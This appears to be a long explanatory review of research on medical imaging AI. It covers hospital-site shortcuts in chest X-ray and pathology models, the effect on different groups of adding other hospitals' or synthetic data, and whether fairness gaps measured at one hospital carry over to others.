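Compton and colleagues divided the test images by whether the hospital alone would give the right answer. If a disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a network can use the shortcut of labeling every patient at A sick and every patient at B healthy. They called the images this shortcut gets right the shortcut group (sick patients at A and healthy patients at B) and the rest the leftover group (healthy patients at A and sick patients at B). Neither is a demographic group. Better recognition of the disease should not reduce accuracy in either group, while use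 of the shortcut should raise accuracy in the shortcut group and lower it in the leftover group. Accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group in 37 of the 47 comparisons with a loss.

Compton and colleagues also point out that the worst subset belonged to the leftover group in 44 of those 47 comparisons. This is weaker evidence, because the same was true in 48 of the 61 comparisons without a loss.

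The decision threshold may explain part of the 43%. Worst-group accuracy depends on the network's decisions, and a network with two outputs, like those in the study, normally chooses the larger one, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Few patients will score that high for a disease that affects 1–7% of them, even if the network ranks them well. Median worst-group accuracy was only 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart. Adding a hospital with a low base rate lowers the scores further, so more sick patients fall below the threshold. In the example of hospitals A and B, a separate threshold at each would remove the whole difference in detection. Compton and colleagues did not report results with thresholds set for each hospital, so it isn't clear how many of the 47 losses would remain.

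The size of the losses is consistent with this explanation. For most diseases, adding a hospital did more harm the lower its base rate was compared with the first hospital's. We would not expect this pattern from the shortcut alone, because hospital and disease are correlated whichever hospital has the higher base rate. However, Compton and colleagues suggest another explanation for some cases. A hospital with many sick patients also supplies more examples of the disease, and this benefit can outweigh the harm from the shortcut.

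Results also depended on the disease. Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but often did harm with pneumonia, although base rates differ several-fold between hospitals for both. Networks detect enlarged hearts more easily, so they may gain less from identifying the hospital. Disease labelling may also have differed between the collections, which Compton and colleagues mention as another possible cause.

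The study does not report errors by sex, race or age. Its results matter for demographic groups to the extent that the groups attend different hospitals, and the same data contain such differences. *FairFedMed* (2025), a benchmark that samples 10,000 images each from CheXpert and MIMIC, found more White and younger patients in CheXpert and more Asian and female patients in MIMIC. Moderate differences in attendance would produce much smaller gaps than the one in the example. If 55% of one group's sick patients and 45% of another's attended hospital A, a 30-point difference in detection between the hospitals would create a gap of 3 points.

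### Balancing the base rates

Removing the correlation between hospital and disease before training would equalize detection rates in the example, but it would make the scores at B far too high. A developer could discard 750 of every 900 healthy patients at B, which would leave 100 sick patients out of 250, or 40%, as at A. Knowing the hospital would then not help predict the disease, and the network would give a faint shadow a score of 67% at both hospitals, although the real risk at B is still 25%.

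Compton and colleagues balanced their data in this way and retrained the networks. Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had done harm. Only 33 of those 45 networks did better than the network trained on one hospital, so in the other 14 of the 47 comparisons, leaving the second hospital out worked at least as well as balancing. In the 61 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had done no harm, balancing made the result worse 26 times.

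Many of the failures probably occur because balancing discards data. To bring NIH's pneumonia rate up to MIMIC's, a developer would have to discard about four-fifths of the NIH images. When Compton and colleagues compared balanced and unbalanced training sets of the same size, balancing did harm in 16% of tasks, down from 27%. They did not try reweighting, which counts some images more heavily without discarding any.

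Balancing can also fail because it makes disease equally common at both hospitals overall, but not necessarily among images that look alike. If the same grey patch is usually disease on one hospital's scanner and usually noise on the other's, what the patch indicates still depends on the hospital. Compton and colleagues cite a theoretical result that this can matter when the hospital can't be identified perfectly from the image. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where the hospital could be predicted from the representations with 93% accuracy instead of about 99%.

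Balancing helped most for diseases whose base rates differed most between hospitals, regardless of which hospital had the higher rate. This supports the shortcut explanation, because the correlation between hospital and disease is strongest for those diseases. A developer can check the difference in base rates for any disease before training.

### Cancer slides and ancestry

Tissue slides also carry traces of the hospital they came from, because laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways. Many networks learn from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US repository with slides from more than 140 institutions. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which institution a slide came from, for six types of cancer. The AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.998. Standard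 methods for evening out the colours lowered the AUROC, but the average stayed above 0.85 for every cancer.

To find out how much other predictions relied on these marks, Howard and colleagues tested networks with and without allowing slides from the same institution to appear in both the training and test sets. Separating the institutions reduced the AUROC for 51 of 56 predictable features, and 20 of them were no longer detectable. Prediction of tumour grade in head and neck cancer, which pathologists read directly from tissue, was unaffected. The AUROC for predicting progression-free survival in one type of lung cancer fell from 0.589 to 0.485, which is no better than guessing.

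The drop was especially large for genetic ancestry. In breast cancer, the AUROC for predicting a patient's ancestry from a slide fell from 0.798 to 0.507. The networks had been recognizing institutions whose patients differed in ancestry. The University of Chicago was the only institution where most patients had African ancestry, and networks trained on other slides from Chicago more often misclassified its patients of European ancestry as African. These networks were predicting ancestry rather than a diagnosis, and only 3 of the 20 Chicago patients had European ancestry. But the mechanism is the same as at hospitals A and B, where the shortcut gives wrong predictions for patients who differ from the local majority.

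### Do large pretrained models still encode the hospital?

Howard and colleagues trained a separate network for each task. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge collection of images, and add a small classifier for their own task. In pathology, the hospital still matters in every model that the following studies tested, although more varied pretraining might be expected to make it matter less.

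de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten such models on 2,000 small pieces of tissue from five cancers and five medical centres. For each piece, they looked at the 50 others with the most similar representations. In nine of the ten models, these neighbours were more likely to come from the same centre than to show the same cancer. From the representations of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer with 83%.

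Their classifier assigned each piece of tissue the most common cancer among its nearest neighbours, so they could also trace each wrong answer to the neighbours that caused it. If the hospital played no role, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same hospital as the misclassified piece. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This is stronger evidence than a network's ability to recognise the hospital, because it links the hospital marks to specific wrong predictions.

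A larger 2026 study included some of the same researchers. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that led the work, the team tested 20 models on tissue from 34 centres and could identify the centre with 88–98% accuracy. One model labelled a clearly malignant piece of tissue as normal with high confidence because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. Models trained on larger and more diverse data did better. Corrections applied after pretraining reduced the risk of such errors but did not eliminate it.

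The marks are becoming weaker in some recent models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes further training for seven pathology models on images of the same tissue with different stains and scanners. Among similar images that share either a tissue class or a medical centre but not both, the proportion that match by class rose from 47% to 84% in the weakest model and from 86% to 91% in the strongest. The paper also cites a comparison of identical slides on different scanners, where calibration changed with the scanner although the AUROC stayed largely stable. The scanner alone can then move a patient across a decision threshold, as in the example of hospitals A and B.

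These studies of pathology models measured errors by hospital, so it is less clear how much of this applies to demographic groups. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* examined such groups directly, comparing a model pretrained on 904,170 retinal photographs from a London eye hospital with one pretrained on equally many from a Chinese diabetes programme. It found fairness gaps between age groups but little effect for sex or ethnicity. However, each model was pretrained on a single cohort, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of pooling data.

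Removing hospital marks would not remove all information about a patient's group either. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million slides from Mount Sinai in New York, which stains and scans its routine slides centrally. Averaged over organs, the AUROC was still 0.83 for predicting sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for self-reported race. For race in breast tissue it was 0.75, whereas Howard and colleagues had found almost no signal for ancestry once they separated the institutions. The two studies differ in their labels and methods, and Chen and colleagues had far more breast cases, which may have made a weak signal in the tissue easier to find.

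Chen and colleagues did not test whether these signals cause diagnostic errors. They cite an analysis of many cancers that found significant differences by race, gender or age in 29.3% of diagnostic tasks, but they caution that such a difference does not show that a model used demographic information. The difference also does not show that the model used information about the hospital. To separate these two explanations, a study would have to compare the groups within each hospital, and then check whether the gap shrinks when the groups attend the hospitals in equal proportions.

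## Does adding data from other sources help groups that a model serves badly?

When a model performs badly for one group, the standard advice is to collect more data on that group. Companies did this after the 2018 Gender Shades audit found unequal errors in commercial face-recognition systems, and overall accuracy often rose as well, as Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) note in *Representation Matters*. The advice works best when the new cases come from the same population as the old ones. Hospitals have often already used all the cases they have, so extra data usually comes from elsewhere. Such data can do harm even when the model does not use the source hospital as a shortcut for its predictions.

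### More cases from the same population

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error into three parts. Bias ($B$) is the error of a model too simple to fit the group. Variance ($V$) comes from chance, because a different sample of training cases would have produced a different model. Noise ($N$) is what nobody could predict from the inputs. The gap between two groups combines the differences in all three:

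$$\text{gap} = \left| (N_A - N_B) + (B_A - B_B) + (V_A - V_B) \right|$$

More training data reduces the error that comes from variance, which is often larger for a small group. Chen and colleagues trained random forests on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples shrank the gap between women's and men's false-negative rates by 40%. Their fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false-negative rates and 8 points in false-positive rates. If the remaining gaps come from noise, closing them without making predictions worse requires measuring something new about each person.

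Rolf and colleagues provide evidence from neural networks. They modelled how a group's error depends on its own number of training cases, $n_g$, and on the total, $n$:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2 \, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2 \, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

The term with $\sigma_g$ shrinks only as the group's own cases increase, the term with $\tau_g$ shrinks as cases from any group are added, and $\delta_g$ stays constant. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, using 1 minus AUROC as the error. For patients aged 55 or over, only cases from their own age group reduced the error, and the exponent $p$ was 0.20. Doubling the number of those cases would then reduce the error by 13%, and halving the error would require 32 times as many cases. For younger patients, older patients' images also reduced the error. The estimates are imprecise,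 and the researchers warn against taking them literally.

The formula also gives the mix of groups in the training data that minimizes the average error in the population. If $p$ is 1 and $\sigma_g$ is the same for both groups, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the training data, because an extra case reduces a group's error more when the group has few cases. In the paper's experiments, the composition of the training data affected performance more consistently than reweighting did.

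However, giving a group a larger share of the training data doesn't always help it. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks that had already been trained on a random sample. They kept the total number of fine-tuning cases fixed and varied each group's share from 0 to 100%. A network that detects fluid around the lungs did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-lesion network was almost 10% less accurate on images from one data source when it was fine-tuned without them.

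The best predictor of these differences was how far apart the two groups' representations were among people with the same diagnosis. In two large pretrained X-ray models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by camera view or procedure raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. But each case that Alloula and colleagues added for one group replaced a case from another, so the study doesn't show what happens when the data set grows.

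### The trade-off in using another hospital's data

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, analyse what happens when a data set grows by taking in cases from elsewhere. A larger sample reduces the error from chance, but a dissimilar source moves the training distribution away from the patients of interest. Suppose a hospital has $n_1$ cases of its own, at a distance $\delta_1$ from its future patients, and adds cases from a second hospital at distance $\delta_2$ until the total is $n$. If distances average in proportion to the number of cases, the combined data has the distance

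$$\delta = \frac{n_1}{n}\,\delta_1 + \left(1 - \frac{n_1}{n}\right)\delta_2$$

For example, suppose the hospital has 1,500 cases at a distance of 0.1 and adds 4,500 others. Assume the error from chance starts at 6 percentage points and halves when the sample quadruples, and each 0.1 of distance adds 1 point of error.

| Training data | Distance | Error from chance | Error from distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
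| 1,500 own cases | 0.1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Plus 4,500 from a similar hospital (0.2) | 0.175 | 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| Plus 4,500 from a dissimilar hospital (0.8) | 0.625 | 3 | 6.25 | 9.25 |

In this example, adding the second hospital's data does harm if its distance is greater than 0.5. The data could also be close for one group and distant for another, so adding it could help one and harm the other.

For the family of distance measures that Shen and colleagues use, the weighted average is only an upper limit on the distance, and the distance only limits how large the error can get. Adding a dissimilar source may therefore do no harm.

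### Tests in intensive care

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of adding data from other hospitals using eICU, a database of 200,859 intensive-care stays at 208 US hospitals. They chose the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 stays, took 1,500 training cases and 400 test cases from each, and predicted which patients would die. They used logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve; LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences of measurements. With logistic regression, adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

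To choose sources in advance, researchers trained a classifier to tell one hospital's patients from another's and used the average probability it gave to the correct hospital as a score. The score is near 0.5 when the two hospitals' patients look alike and near 1 when they are easy to tell apart. Across pairs of hospitals, it had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUROC when a model learned from one hospital and made predictions at the other. This correlation is weak, accounting for about 9% of the variation, but differences in the hospitals' demographic makeup or death rates had no significant correlation with the change. The score worked equally well without outcome labels, and scores from only 50 patients closely matched those from 2,000.

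Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised logistic regression's AUROC at hospital 199 from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar ones lowered it to 0.826. But at hospital 443, even data from the three least similar hospitals slightly improved the LSTM's performance.

The results for racial groups were contradictory. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy at hospital 443 from 58% to 83%, but lowered it at hospital 199 from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples caused the drop. Only 42 of hospital 199's 2,529 patients were Black, and 48 were in the category "Other", so a test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients and eight in "Other". One patient would change a group's accuracy by 12 points or more. Hospital 443 also had very few Asian patients, so its improvement may be no more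 reliable.

Shen and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on census data, with models that included a simple neural network. To predict income in South Dakota, they added 12,000 Californians to a training set of 4,000 South Dakotans. The network's accuracy in South Dakota fell by 2.7 percentage points, both overall and for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. But its accuracy on a test set drawn from both states rose slightly, from 77.4% to 77.9%, so the same addition can help a model meant for both states.

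### Three rules for choosing a source

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied which data would help a particular racial group. They used the same 12 hospitals and the same three types of model. They first trained each model on 1,000 cases from the hospital where they would test it. Then they added 1,000 cases from another hospital, or only that hospital's cases from one group, and measured how the model's accuracy changed for each group. For comparison, they also tried adding 1,000 more cases from the test hospital.

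With logistic regression, the effects of adding data differed between groups. At hospital 458, every addition raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly every addition lowered it for patients categorized as "Other". At hospital 420, additions raised accuracy overall but sometimes lowered it sharply for Black and "Other" patients, even when the new cases came from that hospital.

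Tan and colleagues tried three rules for choosing a source:

- the hospital where the group makes up the largest share of patients
- the hospital with the most cases from the group
- the hospital where the group's patients are most similar to those at the test hospital, according to the score from Shen and colleagues

With logistic regression, none of these properties had a statistically significant relationship with the change in a group's accuracy. The rules were similarly ineffective with LightGBM.

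The neural network gave different results. Data from other hospitals generally lowered the LSTM's overall accuracy, and by more than it did for the simpler models. But Black patients were the only group for which all three rules helped identify useful sources. The three rules provide little independent confirmation of one another, because the hospitals with the most Black patients also tend to have the largest share of them. Hospitals 338 and 199 had large gains for Black patients, but only 1–2% of their patients were Black, so the test sets would have included about six or seven Black patients. Tan and colleagues conclude that the rules are unreliable overall, but the evidence is too limited to rule them out for neural networks.

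A repeat of the study on MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, used elective, emergency and urgent admissions as the three data sources. Again, the effects varied between groups, and neither a group's share nor its number of cases predicted them. These results add little, because the same accuracy changes appear under different groups in two of the tables. For example, a loss of 4.2 percentage points among urgent admissions is listed under Black patients in one table and Asian patients in the other. There were only 17 Black and 12 Asian patients in that category.

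### Is similarity a useful guide?

The two intensive-care papers share two authors, a set of hospitals and a similarity score, but they reach different conclusions about similarity. Shen and colleagues compared whole hospitals, and their correlation of −0.30 is for replacing one hospital's training data with another's. Tan and colleagues looked at one group at a time and added its cases to the existing data. They found no significant relationship with accuracy, their main measure, or with AUROC, which Shen and colleagues used, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement.

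The number of comparisons may explain it better. Twelve hospitals form 132 pairs of a training hospital and a different test hospital, which is enough to detect a correlation of −0.30. Tan and colleagues tested each test hospital separately, with only 11 other hospitals to compare. At that sample size, only a correlation stronger than about 0.6 would be statistically significant, so they would usually miss one as weak as −0.30. Similarity may therefore matter for groups too, but no one has shown that it matters enough to guide the choice among a dozen hospitals.

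### Predicted and true outcome rates

Tan and colleagues propose looking at outcome rates instead. Their mean discrepancy is the difference between the share of a group that a model predicts will have the outcome and the share that does:

$$\text{mean discrepancy} = \left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i) \right| = \frac{|FP - FN|}{n}$$

Here $FP$ is the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed cases. If 10 of 100 patients die and the model predicts 4 deaths, the discrepancy is 6 percentage points. The model missed at least six deaths, so its accuracy is at most 94%. A low discrepancy doesn't guarantee high accuracy, though. A model that predicts 10 deaths, all among patients who survive, has a discrepancy of zero and an accuracy of 80%.

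Adding a hospital's data can change the discrepancy because the hospital's base rate shifts the model's scores, as with the pooled chest X-rays. Shen and colleagues report a death rate of 1.9% at hospital 73 and 5–10% at others. Adding data from a hospital with a high death rate tends to help a group if the model was predicting too few deaths and to harm it if the model was already predicting too many.

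In the eICU experiments, additions that reduced the discrepancy for a minority group also tended to raise the model's accuracy for that group. Tan and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the source that reduces the discrepancy most. But part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the error rate is $(FP + FN)/n$, and when a model produces few false positives, the discrepancy and the error rate are almost the same number. The rule also requires a developer to train a model with each possible source and compare its predictions with known outcomes in the group, and the developer could use those outcomes to compare accuracies directly. Mean discrepancy is therefore more useful for explaining why an addition helped or harmed a group than for choosing a source.

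Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models after adding data, using isotonic regression, which replaces scores with observed outcome rates without reversing the order of any two patients. They fitted it to 200 cases from the same mix of sources as the training data. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst source.

| Source added | Black: before | Black: after | Other: before | Other: after | White: before | White: after |
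|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

("Before" and "after" refer to recalibration.)

Only White patients benefited in every row. Tan and colleagues write that recalibration improved the worst outcomes, but by their figures it made outcomes worse for Black and Other patients. One likely reason is that they fitted a single correction for everyone, using a small sample that was usually majority White.

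They also conclude that choosing a good source matters more than recalibration, because the best source without recalibration usually did better than the worst source with it. However, they identified the best source from the test results, which biases the comparison in favour of choosing a source. When there are many candidates and few test patients in a group, one source is likely to look good by luck. A source chosen in advance would probably give a gain closer to the median, which was at most 1.2 points before recalibration.

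### Synthetic images

If real cases are scarce, developers can generate synthetic ones. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, built RoentGen-v2, a diffusion model that generates chest X-rays from a written description of the findings and the patient's age, sex and race. They used it to make 565,154 images with a more even mix of groups. These included 97,903 X-rays of Asian patients, compared with 2,452 in the real data.

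Training a disease classifier on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards raised its AUROC by an average of 6.5% across five data sets, compared with 2.7% when the two kinds of image were mixed. Training in this order also reduced the underdiagnosis gap by an average of 19.3%. This gap is the difference between the best- and worst-served groups in the share of sick patients whom the classifier labels as having no finding. For groups defined by sex and race, it fell from 26 to 21 percentage points at the hospital that supplied the training data, and from 12.3 to 9.9 points on CheXpert, an external test set.

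Other gaps did not shrink. At the training hospital, the AUROC gap between groups defined by sex and race stayed at 0.149. On the PadChest collection, the gap between groups defined by sex and age rose from 0.295 to 0.315, a change within the margin of error. Moroianu and colleagues did not compare their images with an equally large synthetic set that kept the original mix of groups, so the benefits may come from the number of images and not from their balance.

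A generator can't show how a disease looks in a group if its training images don't contain that information. RoentGen-v2 learned from one hospital and one type of X-ray view, and it produced fewer acceptable images of Asian patients than of other groups. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) describes a case where synthetic data can add information because the generator also learns from outside collections, including unlabelled images from the place of use. It warns that such a generator can also introduce biases.

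Newer generators seem to produce more useful images. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), classifiers trained only on CompDiff's synthetic X-rays typically had a higher AUROC than those trained only on RoentGen-v2's, in all ten sex, race and age groups. These gains are relative to RoentGen-v2's images, not to real ones.

Synthetic images can also widen a gap. In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise five skin diseases and measured the demographic parity gap between skin tones. The gap was 18.2 without synthetic images, 25.0 with images from an ordinary diffusion model, and 4.5 with their own method, which oversamples rare combinations of group and disease and uses doctors' preferences between images. Their method also reweights the classifier's training examples, so the images may not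 account for all of the improvement. The skin data set had only 2,150 photographs, about 11% of them of dark skin, and results on other data sets were mixed.

Such improvements are also hard to measure in small groups. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, point out that the margin of error for a minority group is often larger than the bias that a test is meant to detect. They therefore also generated synthetic patients for testing, and tests on these ranked the groups in the same order as tests on a large set of real patients. But a correct ranking doesn't show how large a gap is. If a generator misrepresents how a disease looks in one group, using it for both training and testing could hide the error.

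## Does an imaging model that is fair at one hospital stay fair at others?

Developers who narrow a model's fairness gap usually measure the result on patients from the training hospitals, but other hospitals then use the model on their own patients. Yang and colleagues tested how this change of hospital affects fairness, using several thousand chest X-ray networks. Networks that were fairer at the training hospital were often no fairer elsewhere, although higher accuracy did carry over to other hospitals.

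### 3,456 networks from one hospital

Yang and colleagues trained each network on MIMIC, the collection from Boston, to do one of four tasks: detect an enlarged heart, detect fluid around the lungs, detect a collapsed lung, or recognise an X-ray with no finding. For each task, they grouped patients in four ways (by age, sex, race, and race and sex combined) and used six training methods, each with 12 settings and three random starts per setting. This gave 4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 networks.

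One method was ordinary training. Another resampled the data so that all groups were equally common, and a third, GroupDRO, focused on the group with the highest loss. Two adversarial methods, DANN and CDANN, penalised a network if a second network could recognise the patient's group from the first network's representation. The last method averaged the network's weights over the course of training and ignored groups.

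Yang and colleagues measured fairness using the rate of the error most likely to delay treatment. This is the false-negative rate for the three diseases and the false-positive rate for "no finding", where a false positive means that a sick patient is labeled healthy. They compared this rate between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80, between women and men, between Black and White patients, and between Black women and White men.

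They then tested the networks on five other collections.

| Collection | Place | Images | Race recorded | No finding | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (training) | Boston | 357,167 | Yes | 39.8% | 3.4% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | Yes | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | No | 53.8% | 4.7% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | No | not labelled | 28.4% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | No | 34.9% | 0.3% |
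| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | No | 41.2% | 0.7% |

(Compton and colleagues used a smaller selection of images, so their base rates differ slightly.) CheXpert is the only external collection that records race, so everything the study found about race outside Boston comes from one other US hospital.

### Demographic encoding and fairness gaps in Boston

Demographic encoding is the degree to which a network's representation of an image reveals the patient's group. Yang and colleagues measured it by freezing each trained network and fitting a logistic regression to predict the group from the network's representations. They used the regression's AUROC on new images as the measure, although a more flexible classifier might find information about the group that the regression misses.

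Networks with ordinary training encoded age, race and sex for every task and had fairness gaps for all of them. The largest gap, between age groups, reached 30 percentage points. Gaps in other kinds of imaging varied widely. One network missed retinal disease 43 points more often in one age group than in another, while the gaps for skin photographs were below 2 points.

Among the chest X-ray networks, those that encoded age, race or sex more strongly also had larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.71 for fluid around the lungs and race, and 0.59 for a collapsed lung and sex. Judging by the P values, each correlation is based on only about 25 to 35 networks.

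Yang and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that networks use demographic information as a shortcut, but they acknowledge that a network can encode this information without using it. Using it may also not be a mistake on the training data. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, reports that 64% of the MIMIC images of patients aged 18–40 have no finding, compared with 23% for those over 80. A calibrated network with a threshold of 50% would therefore clear a younger patient with an ambiguous X-ray and flag an older one. This is the same mechanism as with hospital marks, except that age may remain informative at the next hospital.

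Yang and colleagues tried to remove the influence of base rates by balancing the test images so that disease was equally common in every combination of age and race. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained. These could still be due to base rates, because the networks learned the base rates in training, and balancing the test images doesn't change the score a network gives each image.

Existing methods could close many of the gaps in Boston. For enlarged hearts, ordinary training left a gap of 20 points between the age groups. GroupDRO and DANN closed it while keeping a similar AUROC. However, among the "no finding" networks, those with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. Their average precision was also lower. Some trade-off of this kind is expected when base rates differ this much.

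### Accuracy carried over, fairness often did not

Yang and colleagues found that the networks' AUROC in Boston correlated strongly with their AUROC on the external images in each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping. A developer who picked the most accurate network in Boston would therefore also get one of the more accurate networks elsewhere.

The correlation for fairness varied widely across the 16 pairs of condition and demographic attribute. For fluid around the lungs and age, it was 0.98, so the gap in Boston was an excellent guide to the gap elsewhere. For a collapsed lung and the combination of race and sex, it was −0.50, so networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five pairs and positive but below 0.5 for another three. For the remaining eight, fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere.

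Accuracy and fairness differ here partly because they are measured differently. AUROC depends only on how a network ranks patients. The fairness gap would be less stable than an overall AUROC even if nothing else changed, because it also depends on a threshold and is the difference between two error rates, each of which Yang and colleagues estimated from only some of the patients.

Fairness at one hospital can fail to carry over to another, as the network mentioned earlier shows. That network, which was not one of the 3,456, learned to recognise "no finding" on CheXpert images from Stanford and then read MIMIC images from Boston. Its gap in false-positive rates between women and men grew from almost nothing to 3.2 points. A false positive here is a sick patient wrongly cleared, so in Boston the network missed illness in a larger share of sick women than of sick men. Because the gap was already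 almost zero at Stanford, a method for reducing it there would have made little difference.

The cause may involve the base rates reported in the preprint. At Stanford, 10.2% of women's images and 9.9% of men's have no finding, compared with 42.6% and 37.2% in Boston. A change in base rates alone would not affect the false-positive rate of an unchanged network with an unchanged threshold, so either the sick patients in Boston looked different, perhaps because their disease was milder or because the hospitals label images differently, or the threshold had moved. Yang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset to maximise the F1 score, which combines the true-positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are correct. If they also did this for the external datasets, the higher base rate in Boston would usually favour a lower threshold, which classifies more sick patients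 of both sexes as having no finding.

### Rankings and thresholds

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, separated the two possible causes of a gap: poor ranking in one group and a threshold that suits some groups better than others. They took nine public networks that turn images into representations and fitted a simple classifier to each one for each of 13 chest X-ray findings, which gave 117 models. The training images came from several collections. Each model had one threshold for all groups and hospitals, set to detect 80% of positive cases in the validation data.

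Within MIMIC, the AUROC did not differ significantly between racial groups in any of the 117 models, but the false-positive rate did in 107. In the median model, the group with the highest rate had 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the lowest rate. Within CheXpert, the false-positive rate differed significantly in 54 models, with a median difference of 6 per 100. The two hospitals' figures are not exactly comparable, because the CheXpert test set had no Hispanic group, and the difference between the highest and lowest rates tends to be smaller when there are fewer groups.

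The groups may still differ somewhat in AUROC, because the test could have missed a moderate difference. In MIMIC, a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant. The median difference was 0.06, and chance alone would produce 0.046 of that.

Groups with the lowest false-positive rate also tended to have the lowest true-positive rate, meaning more missed disease, so it isn't obvious which group the model serves worse. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers and hospitals examine the threshold for each group before they retrain a model. Separate thresholds could reduce such gaps without retraining, but they would make a patient's race part of the decision. They would not be enough to fix the gaps between age groups, where the AUROC differed significantly within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models.

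The results for sex are the most direct evidence on whether fairness carries over, because they come from five collections and each model's threshold was the same in all five.

| Collection | Patients in the test | Models tested | Models with a significant difference in false-positive rate between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | 13,438 | 54 | 46 (85%) |
| MIMIC | 11,179 | 117 | 93 (79%) |
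| CheXpert | 9,810 | 117 | 55 (47%) |
| VinDr | about 3,000 | 90 | 36 (40%) |
| NIH | 2,797 | 54 | 0 |

A significant difference is easier to find in a larger test, which may explain part of the order. Test size is unlikely to explain why VinDr and NIH differ so much, since they have similar numbers of patients. But the findings tested also vary between collections. All of them contributed training images, so the comparison isn't an external test like the one from Boston.

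Lotfinia and colleagues also show that pooling data from different hospitals can distort a fairness gap. When they combined the patients of all hospitals, the difference in AUROC between racial groups became significant in 40 of the 117 models, although it was not significant in any model within either hospital. One model for detecting collapsed lungs raised false alarms on 34% of Asian patients' X-rays and 11% of Hispanic patients'. But 77% of the Asian patients came from CheXpert and all the Hispanic patients came from MIMIC, so this gap may reflect differences between the hospitals as well as between the groups.

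The same problem affects the correlations from Yang and colleagues, who merged their five external collections into one. By their counts, NIH supplies about 39% of the merged images of patients aged 18–40 but only 1.4% of those of patients over 80. A gap between these age groups may therefore reflect how a network performs at NIH. The problem doesn't arise for race, because all the external data on race comes from CheXpert.

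### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

If a network's fairness in Boston doesn't reliably predict its fairness elsewhere, developers need another way to choose among networks. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules, each based on choosing the network with the highest or lowest value of some measure in the training hospital's data. They considered only networks whose AUROC was within 5% of that of the best ordinarily trained network. Their benchmark was the network that was fairest in the external results. They scored each rule by how much larger its network's fairness gap was than the benchmark's, averaged over 42 settings. In this part of the study, they kept the five external collections separate, which avoids the problem with merging.

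Picking the network that encoded the least demographic information came closer to the benchmark than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston (P = 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴). Among the training methods, DANN, which removes demographic information, did best (P = 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ against ordinary training).

These numbers give little information about the size of the benefit. With 42 settings, a test of this type could not produce such a small P value even if one rule had beaten the other in every setting. The test appears to have compared 1,000 random resamples of the settings for each rule. Drawing more resamples lowers the P value without adding any patients, and four times as many would have doubled the test statistic.

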